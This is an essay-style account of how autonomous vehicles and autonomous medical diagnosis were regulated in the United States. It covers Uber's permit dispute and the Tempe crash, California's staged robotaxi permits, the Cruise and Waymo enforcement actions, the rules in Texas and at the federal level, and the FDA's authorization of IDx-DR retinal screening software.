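The DMV adopted its testing rules in September 2014. Companies had to train their drivers, test under controlled conditions first, and report crashes. They could not charge passengers. They also had to report each year how often the driver or the system switched off automated driving, which is called a disengagement. These conditions appear in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*.

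Arizona required no permit for self-driving cars. In August 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, issued an executive order that encouraged companies to test and run them there. That day, he also held a joint press conference with Uber about the company's $25,000 gift to the University of Arizona, according to The Guardian's *Arizona governor and Uber kept self-driving program secret, emails reveal* (2018). Uber told the newspaper it had suggested some concepts for the order.

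Accounts differ on whether the order required a person in the car. The Guardian says it required a safety driver, except in pilot programs on university campuses. The NTSB interprets it as allowing cars with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. The order also created an oversight committee of eight state employees, only one of whom, according to The Guardian, could be considered an expert in the technology. By March 2018, the committee had met once and made no recommendations.

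States were by then competing openly for self-driving vehicle testing. The analysis of California's SB 1298 had cited Nevada's law and bills in four other states as reasons to act. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required". A Nevada official told the Las Vegas Sun that the German truck maker Daimler had come there to test mainly because of the state's regulation.

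It is unclear how much the competition achieved. Smith, the law professor, told the same newspaper that passing a law had not clearly led to more testing anywhere, because existing law often already allowed it. Arizona attracted Waymo, Intel and General Motors' Cruise as well as Uber. But California, which had stricter rules, had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver by January 2019. Many of these companies had their engineers in California, which may have mattered more to them than having to get a permit and pay the $150 fee.

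### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. Twenty other companies had one, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*.

Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving program, set out the company's legal position in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. California's rules applied to cars that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring them. Levandowski argued that Uber's cars could not do this, so they were not legally "autonomous vehicles". He compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system for which the DMV required no permit. Because trained operators were watching, he considered Uber's cars "no different than any other car on the road".

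The argument had some factual support. The driver took control more than a dozen times in under 30 minutes during a demonstration the day before the launch, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. But SB 1298 required a test driver to monitor the car. If needing a monitor put a car outside the law, a company could avoid the testing rules for as long as its technology was unreliable, which is when the public most needs them. Uber's system was also meant to go beyond driver assistance. The NTSB later described it as designed to be fully automated along a mapped route.

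On launch day, the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, wrote to Uber that it was operating illegally and had to stop. The same day, a video showed one of Uber's cars running a red light, which Uber blamed on the person at the wheel. Two days later the company said it would continue, although California's attorney general had threatened to seek an injunction, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Defying California, Uber Won't Stop Self-Driving Cars*.

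On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles, KQED reported. The agency also offered to speed up a permit application. Uber stopped the pilot, and its cars left for Arizona by truck the next morning (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). "California may not want you, but we do," Ducey said in a statement quoted by KPBS (2016).

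Uber had been testing in Arizona since August. It had told the governor's office by email, but neither announced the tests, according to The Guardian. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Did Governor allow Uber to test self-driving cars in secret?* reported that Ducey denied the program was secret. Uber later applied for the California permit it had refused to seek and received it in March 2017.

The Verge suggested that Uber acted as it did because permit holders had to disclose their disengagements. That is plausible, given how often the driver had intervened in the demonstration, but Uber did not confirm it.

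### Why the ride-hailing tactic failed

The same approach had already worked for Uber in Arizona. After the previous governor vetoed a favorable ride-hailing bill in 2014, the company kept operating even though its drivers risked fines. Ducey then told officials not to pursue the drivers and signed a law legalizing the service in 2015.

In San Francisco, Uber had too few users to defend it. Sixteen cars running for a week could not attract as many dependent customers as had emailed officials in Virginia and New York. Most of the people who spoke up were critics. Cyclists complained that the cars could not make a legal right turn across a bike lane. Mayor Ed Lee backed the DMV, although he called himself a strong supporter of self-driving cars. Ride-hailing had mainly threatened taxi owners, but a self-driving car that ran a red light could hurt anyone crossing the street.

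The rule was also hard to argue against. The legislature had written it for self-driving cars only four years earlier, so Uber could not call it outdated, as it had called taxi medallions. Twenty companies had complied, and a permit was cheap and quick to get.

Enforcement was also easy. Uber owned the 16 Volvos, so the DMV could take them all off the road by revoking their registrations, without waiting for a court. In ride-hailing, by contrast, the cars belonged to thousands of individual drivers, whom officials had to find and fine one by one.

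Barry and Pollman's account of regulatory entrepreneurship fits both Uber's failure in California and its departure for Arizona, which resembles its move to the suburbs when Portland refused to admit it. The episode is only a weak test of whether a fait accompli works, because California acted before anyone had come to rely on the service. It does not show whether the state could have removed 1,600 cars that had been operating for two years.

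### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
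| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not one on the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and recognizes an emergency, but holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
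| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gradually and relied on the safety driver, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

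Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies believed that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Disabling the system broke no federal safety standard because none required automatic emergency braking.

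That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

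The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. The previous autumn, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one person doing both jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. The company had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency, and Uber had no effective safeguard against it. Levandowski's 2016 claim that monitoring made these cars like any others depended on drivers actually watching the road.

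Insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department also contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had issued a new order requiring companies that ran cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely after a failure. Uber submitted nothing, because companies that kept a person in the car did not have to.

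California's permit might not have prevented Herzberg's death, because it required driver training and active monitoring, which Uber's written policy already required. The NTSB wanted states to also have experts review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before testing began. A reviewer could have found the weakness in Uber's oversight by asking how the company would know whether its drivers were watching the road.

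### What Arizona and Uber did next

Uber stopped testing in every city immediately after the crash. Eight days later, Governor Ducey suspended the company's testing in Arizona, calling the death "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

The suspension applied only to Uber. In November 2019 the NTSB found that Arizona still had not changed its testing requirements, and that any other company could test there as Uber had. Ducey had created a research institute in October 2018 to help develop policy, but he had not created an application process.

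Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, did more in response to the crash than Arizona. Its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. Companies that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front or extra training for a single driver. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one.

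Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Most of these precautions were available before she died, but no American authority had required them.

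### Cars with no driver, and the outcome in each state

California's rules for cars with no driver took effect in April 2018, more than three years after the deadline in SB 1298. The state had approved them in February, before the fatal crash in Tempe. They created one permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment, meaning public use outside a testing program. To test a car without a driver, a company had to monitor it remotely at all times and have first tested it in controlled conditions that closely resembled those in which it was meant to operate.

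Of the four outcomes described earlier, Nevada best fits the one in which permission is granted first, because the state had little existing practice to ratify apart from the probable trip around Lake Tahoe. However, the permission was largely Google's idea, and the company helped write its terms.

Arizona also gave permission first, with Ducey's order coming a year before Uber's tests there. But the order changed little legally, because nothing in state law had prevented testing. After the crash, the state withdrew permission from one company but kept the general permission in place. This is weak evidence of a fait accompli, because Arizona never tried to withdraw the general permission. The governor wanted the industry there, which alone could explain why he left the rules as they were.

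California approved Google's supervised tests after they had begun, with conditions, but ended Uber's pilot within a week. Cars without a driver needed permission before they could use public roads, so the Department of Motor Vehicles' long delay kept them off. By late January 2019 the department had issued one permit for driverless testing, to Waymo, and none for deployment.

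## Robotaxis under staged permits, 2018 to 2026

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week across the United States, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). To sell driverless rides in California, it needed a series of permits from two state agencies, with each permit allowing slightly more than the last.

### Two agencies and their permits

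California's DMV decides whether a car may use public roads without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates vehicles for hire, decides whether the company may carry the public and charge for it. In 2026 these were the steps for an ordinary passenger car:

| Step | Agency | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Earlier tests in controlled conditions, $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, trained drivers with clean records, a safety case |
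| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver throughout the intended operating domain, an assessment of the data, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | DMV | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, records of crashes and stranded cars, a safety case that satisfies the DMV |
| Carrying passengers free | CPUC | A vehicle-for-hire permit, the matching DMV testing permit, regular data on operations |
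| Charging fares | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit, a passenger safety plan, data on every trip |

The testing requirements come from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, and the deployment requirements from its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), by the law professors Smith and Wansley, describes the CPUC's part. Smith argued in 2014 that automated driving was probably already legal, and now also consults for California.

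A company can offer free rides while it is still testing, so members of the public may ride in a car before the DMV has approved it for deployment.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The DMV judges the substance of the safety case and may consult outside experts, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). NHTSA, the federal agency, has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety reports for nearly a decade but does not approve or comment on them.

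The mileage minimum is modest, since fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. The DMV has more control through its discretion, because it must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. California introduced the minimums in April 2026, after Waymo and Cruise had gone through these steps. Until then, companies only had to report how far they had driven and how often they had crashed.

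Few companies advanced far through California's permit stages. When the state's rules for driverless cars came in, 50 manufacturers had permits to test with a driver, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Six later joined the California Public Utilities Commission's passenger pilots, and two, Cruise and Waymo, applied to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

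A company with a deployment permit must apply for further approval before it expands its operating domain to a new type of road, a new area or different hours, or raises speeds by more than 15 mph, and it must first drive another 25,000 test miles. The CPUC may then also have to approve the change. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV let Waymo expand into areas including San Diego and Sacramento on November 21, 2025, and the company then asked the CPUC to approve a revised passenger safety plan.

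Testing permits expire after two years, so a company has to apply to keep testing. Once it has a deployment permit, it can operate without reapplying until it gives up the permit or the DMV acts to suspend or revoke it.

### The vote of August 2023

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Until then, Cruise could charge fares only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge fares only with a safety driver in the car.

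San Francisco had asked the commission to wait. City officials had counted nearly 600 incidents involving driverless cars since mid-2022, and the fire department reported 55 incidents of cars interfering with its crews in 2023 alone. Cars had stopped in traffic, blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes. The city thought its count was too low because companies did not have to report such incidents. But the count did not show whether the cars were worse than human drivers, who also block fire engines.

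Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer at Cruise, voted in favor. He acknowledged that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist, but he believed the technology could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted against because she wanted more information about the effect on emergency crews. The commission took the biggest step in its staged process without the comparison that would have shown whether the step was justified.

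The CPUC's requirements help explain why the city's evidence had so little effect. The passenger safety plan covers risks to riders, such as getting in and out safely or reaching a remote operator, but most of the city's complaints concerned people outside the car. San Francisco also had no veto, since the state had reserved the decision for its own agencies.

San Francisco's experience affected later rules. California police had no clear way to cite a car without a driver until a 2024 statute let them send the company a notice of noncompliance. Under the 2026 rules, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. These duties match the fire department's complaints so closely that the city's deployment very probably shaped them.

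### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise kept its new permission for less than eleven weeks. About a week after the vote, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV made the company cut its fleet in half.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. She survived with serious injuries. According to Cruise's later recall report, the software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash, but only if the software has correctly identified what happened.

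Cruise misled reporters and regulators by describing the first collisions without mentioning the dragging. When the DMV learned about the dragging, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's permit too, and Cruise halted its driverless service across the country.

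Cruise had been one of the two leading American robotaxi companies before October 2, 2023, but it never sold another driverless ride after the suspension. It later paid a federal fine of $1.5 million. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, closed the robotaxi business and moved the work into driver-assistance features for ordinary cars. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only reason.

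Cruise had obtained every permit the state required, but the permits did not prevent the crash, and the company at first gave officials an incomplete account of it. Smith has argued that the best available guide to the safety of automated vehicles is whether the company behind them is trustworthy. On that view, Cruise's misleading account was as serious a warning as the crash.

### Waymo and the freeways

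Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars started driving into freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic. Its safety committee met on April 20 to review an incident from April 11 and several others (Neowin, *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*). There were 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, filed a federal recall and updated its software. By July 29 its cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

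The update did not solve the problem. On November 5, the three cars near Burlingame drove into the closed zone on Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, Potter reported. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

On November 11, the DMV acted on a finding of imminent hazard, which it based on the repeated entries into zones where people were working. It restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, but only on freeways. Waymo could still test there with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which put it back at the first step of California's permit process on freeways while it was still selling driverless rides on city streets.

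To return, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the freeway. The DMV gave no timetable.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order had no legal force. It had offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California decision thus set a practical precedent elsewhere, though a weak one, since Waymo could end a voluntary pause at any time.

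### Removing a permit or part of a domain

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | A car dragged a pedestrian | Cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones |
| DMV's grounds | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | An imminent hazard on freeways |
| What the company lost | All driverless operation in the state | Driverless operation on freeways |
| What it could still do | Test with a driver | Sell driverless rides on city streets, test on freeways with a driver |
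| Elsewhere | The company halted its driverless service | The company halted freeway rides |

A partial restriction is easier to order because fewer people lose something they rely on. A Waymo passenger in Los Angeles may have a slower trip to the airport but can still get there. If the DMV had only been able to suspend the whole service, it might have waited until somebody was hurt. The company is also more likely to survive, and it can gather evidence about a repair while still earning money.

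California's April 2026 rules set out these intermediate powers. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, its operating hours, or the roads and weather in which its cars operate, or require a person in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may then request a hearing, which the DMV must arrange within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV did something similar informally in 2023, when it had Cruise halve its fleet.

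These powers are most useful when a problem affects only part of the operating domain. A mistake in a freeway construction zone is especially dangerous because traffic is fast and crews are on the road, which is a good reason to begin there. But city streets have construction zones too, and Waymo writes the software for both, so the freeway order does not show that its cars handle roadworks well at 25 mph.

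A partial limit would have been a poor response to Cruise's conduct, because the DMV would have had to decide which roads were still safe using information from a company that had just misled it. It was therefore consistent for one order to restrict operation locally over a local fault and for the other to remove the whole permission over unreliable reporting.

The freeway order shows that officials can withdraw a popular service if it is separate from the rest of a company's operations. They might find it much harder to withdraw Waymo's city service than Cruise's. Cruise had been selling rides at all hours for less than three months when officials withdrew its service. CBS News reported that when Waymo's territory expanded in November 2025, the company said it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

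### Tesla in Texas

Texas had no comparable series of permits. A 2017 law let companies run a driverless car if it could obey traffic laws, was insured, had a recording device, and met federal standards. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. Tesla began selling rides in Austin on June 22, 2025, using a small number of Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Two days before Tesla launched its service, Governor Greg Abbott signed a bill that required companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service and let the Texas motor vehicle department suspend or restrict a company whose cars endangered the public. A group of legislators asked Tesla to wait until the law took effect that September, but it went ahead. Even after the law took effect, the state had to write detailed rules before it could require authorization, so Tesla operated without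 it for many months.

The legislature passed the bill before Tesla carried its first paying passenger, so the launch cannot have caused the law. Waymo was already operating in Austin, and lawmakers probably knew Tesla's launch was coming, since the company had announced its plans months before.

The Texas law still requires much less than California's rules. A company must declare that its cars meet the state's conditions and supply a plan for emergency crews, but does not have to complete a minimum number of test miles. The state ratified existing services with light conditions and gave itself the power to roll them back, which it had previously lacked.

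Tesla's behavior in California is good evidence that the difference in permit rules affected how much autonomy cars had on the road. In July 2025, the company started a ride service in the Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat, because its only DMV permit was for testing with a driver. That same summer, it gave similar cars more autonomy in the state that required less evidence. This does not establish which state made the better choice.

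Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, also relies on companies' written statements. As Smith and Wansley explain, its statute largely adopted the approach of the governor's earlier order. For paid rides, Arizona applies its ride-hailing law, except for provisions that could reasonably apply only to a human driver.

### The federal position in 2026

At the federal level, NHTSA has never adopted a standard for how well an automated car must drive. It can investigate, seek recalls and set safety standards for vehicles. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, though it dropped some minor crashes from the requirement in 2025. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a company that installs its system in an ordinary car that meets existing standards needs no federal permission.

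A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. NHTSA used to leave such requests unanswered for so long that some companies withdrew them, but in 2025 it promised faster decisions. That August it gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption for demonstrations. In August 2026 it granted Zoox a commercial exemption for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, the most the statute allows. Zoox could then use its 105 demonstration vehicles for paid rides, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*.

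In this decision, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. It could consider whether a vehicle without a brake pedal stopped as quickly as one with a pedal, but no federal standard addressed whether the software would brake for a child.

Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that driving performance was therefore "not a central consideration" in meeting the standards. He thought this would help Tesla certify its two-seat Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla had not applied for an exemption and was counting on the government to remove the rules that stood in its way. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety objected that officials were favoring mass deployment without evidence that the cars were safe.

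NHTSA is working with a consortium of technical experts to develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles over the next three years. The drafters will have much more data than was available in 2018. Fleets are also already in service, which makes it more likely that the standards will describe what those fleets can do.

States can fill part of the gap, as California has. But according to Covington, California's equipment requirements, such as a device that lets emergency crews talk to remote staff, may intrude on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. Leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the state's new rules. If Congress or a court did so, companies might no longer have to show the state how their cars drive before selling rides.

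### The case for not waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many American lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. Their model compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over the long term in every case they examined, often more than half a million.

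As a simplified example, suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer take over a quarter of all driving. These cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, or 10,000 over a decade. If driverless cars would have become 90% safer by the end of that decade anyway, a country that waited for the safer ones would have lost 10,000 people and gained nothing. Waiting is better only if it makes the later cars safer, speeds up their adoption or prevents something worse, such as a scandal that turns the public against the technology.

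The argument for early deployment is strong if the first cars are safer. But regulators have to decide before they know whether the cars are safer, since a company would need to drive an enormous distance to prove a 10% advantage. The model's early deployment policy therefore requires knowledge that officials lacked in August 2023, as Reynolds acknowledged. Kalra and Groves also counted total deaths, but a policy that reduces the total can still put new risks on particular people, such as pedestrians who never ride in robotaxis and have not chosen to help test them.

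Waymo's results are the best evidence that early deployment can work. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter. The 82% advantage is far larger than the 10% in the RAND model, and nobody could have measured it if the cars had stayed on test tracks.

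The comparison leaves out several things:

- Crash figures do not include the events that led to the freeway order. A car that drives through a closed construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count of injuries, and may even add safe miles. The same is true of a car that delays a fire engine.
- An average across all roads can hide a weakness on some of them. Waymo had driven on city streets for years before it carried the public on freeways.
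- Part of the benefit may come from the vehicles. The average American car is more than twelve years old, and Smith and Wansley point out that moving trips into newer cars could make roads safer even with people driving.
- The record belongs to earlier versions of the software. An update can introduce a new fault, and the July update left an old one.
- Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions, since American traffic kills someone only about once every 80 million miles.

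Cruise had favorable statistics too. In April 2023 it reported that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. Waymo's record covers more than 270 times as many miles and is much harder to dismiss, but Cruise's good average did not show how its software would respond to an unusual crash, or how the company would report one.

Waymo's figures are a good reason to let it keep driving on city streets, but a weak reason to let it return to freeways before it has fixed the problem there. They also offer little help in judging Tesla or Zoox, whose cars use different hardware and software. Unlike a general rule that driverless cars are safer than people, California's rules allow for these distinctions, because they require each company to provide evidence about its own system and each part of its operating domain.

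### Regulating before one company dominates

Early deployment can settle questions of market structure as well as safety. Smith and Wansley expect robotaxi markets to become concentrated because a larger network is more efficient. When many people request rides, the next passenger is likely to be close to where the last one got out. This advantage of scale is a form of Arthur's increasing returns. Waymo's cars in San Francisco still drive without a passenger more than 40% of the time, and a smaller competitor would probably do worse.

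A dominant company could raise fares without losing many customers if people had sold their cars and public transport had declined. Smith and Wansley want regulators to act before that happens. They propose that cities and states let any qualified company enter the market, ban contracts that lock customers in, and make competing services available through a single app. They also want fares to be transparent and not vary from rider to rider. Finally, they want companies to keep enough cars available for emergencies, since a fleet sized for profitable everyday service may be too small for an evacuation.

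Smith and Wansley think the opportunity to regulate robotaxis will pass. Automated driving is "not yet politically entrenched", and a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than tens of millions of private motorists. Once robotaxis become popular, their passengers may resist new requirements, as Uber's passengers did. Smith and Wansley cite Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are well understood, but they believe officials already know enough about congestion, privacy and monopoly to start before the evidence is complete.

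Smith and Wansley's prediction of dominance may be wrong. Baidu, a Chinese competitor, says it can build a complete robotaxi for less than $30,000, while Waymo's equipment alone has cost up to $100,000 a car. Carmakers may also sell automated cars to private owners, who would have less use for taxis. Rules that apply only to robotaxis could push people back toward ordinary cars. They accept this last point and would rather charge all vehicles for pollution and congestion on the same terms, using robotaxi-only rules as a last resort.

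The proposal for open entry is also hard to reconcile with California's permits. Waymo can spread the cost of a safety case over thousands of cars, but a new company must pay for one before it sells a ride. If the state lowers the requirements to attract competitors, it gives up some of the evidence that let it respond to Cruise and Waymo. It would give up less by publishing successful safety cases with trade secrets removed. Later applicants could then reuse parts of the argument, as small drone operators did with the first film companies' exemptions, but would still have to test their own cars.

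## Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing: permission before use, 2018 to 2026

Under American law, once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized the first medical device of a new kind, later makers can get theirs cleared by showing that it is equivalent to the first. The first authorization is therefore a formal precedent, and the first maker must get it before selling the device. A robotaxi company in California, by contrast, has to make its own safety case even if a competitor has already made a similar one.

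### How a first device becomes the template

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device falls into class III, the strictest, even if it is fairly harmless, because nothing on the market is similar enough to compare it with. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review.

The De Novo route lets the maker ask for class I or II instead. The maker must show that the general rules for all devices, sometimes with extra requirements called special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA classified six kinds of device this way in October 2018 to reduce the burden of premarket approval, according to *CDRH Issues Final Orders on 6 Medical Device Classifications* (Mulero, 2018). Special controls apply to a whole type of device, so they also bind later competitors.

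The authorized device can then serve as a predicate. A later maker files a 510(k) notification, arguing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

The FAA similarly let small drone operators reuse the film companies' safety arguments. The agency chose to do this to save time, whereas Congress wrote such reuse into medical device law.

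### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often with no early symptoms. Many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination that would detect the damage. IDx-DR, made by an Iowa company now called Digital Diagnostics, analyzes photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office, and no clinician has to read them. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, it advises another test in 12 months.

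The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 and created a new category for it, the "retinal diagnostic software device", according to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. (Innolitics is a medical-software consultancy that publishes copies of FDA records.)

The evidence came from a trial that Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. A specialist reading center in Wisconsin judged the same patients from more detailed images, without knowing the software's answer. For 819 people, both the software and the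 center produced a usable result:

| | Reading center found more than mild disease | Reading center did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, was 87.4% (173 of 198). Specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears, was 89.5% (556 of 621). Abràmoff and colleagues had deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients, and after adjusting for this they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The company had committed in advance to beating 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

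An eye specialist would examine the 65 people with false alarms and correct the mistake, but the 25 missed patients would go home with advice to return in a year, and nobody would check the result. The software is therefore fully autonomous only when it gives a negative result. The trial measured accuracy, so it could not show whether patients who tested positive went to the specialist or kept more of their sight.

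The special controls cover much of what a skeptic would ask. A maker must:

- describe its algorithms and analyze what could go wrong, including poor images and operator mistakes
- report sensitivity and specificity from clinical testing under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals
- test how results vary between users and cameras
- train operators and check that the training works
- have a protocol for judging which later changes could affect safety
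- warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical

The FDA specified the kind of evidence it wanted but set no minimum sensitivity, leaving the acceptable score to be decided for each application.

### Later clearances and predicate drift

Eyenuk was the first competitor to use the new category. The FDA cleared its EyeArt software in August 2020, with IDx-DR as the predicate. An updated IDx-DR followed in June 2021, according to Innolitics' *K203629* (2021). A year later, a further version used that update as its predicate. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, from another competitor, under the same regulation in November 2022, according to Innolitics' *K221183* (2022). In a trial with 531 subjects, it had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%.

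A known weakness of this system is that small differences can add up. Suppose the FDA accepts a new device whose sensitivity is three percentage points below its predicate's, because the gap is within the margin of error. If this happens four times in a row, with each new device compared only with the one before, sensitivity can fall from 87% to 75%. The last device would miss 250 of every 1,000 people with the disease, compared with 130 for the first.

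The standard warning about clearance by equivalence is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. The FDA cleared it in 2005 as equivalent to earlier implants, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predicates back through more than five decades of designs.

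Retinal software has better protection against this, because every maker must test its product on patients against an independent judgment of who has the disease. The figures published so far do not show a decline. AEYE Health's sensitivity target was 82%, three points lower than IDx-DR's, but its specificity target was higher, and its product did better than IDx-DR on both measures.

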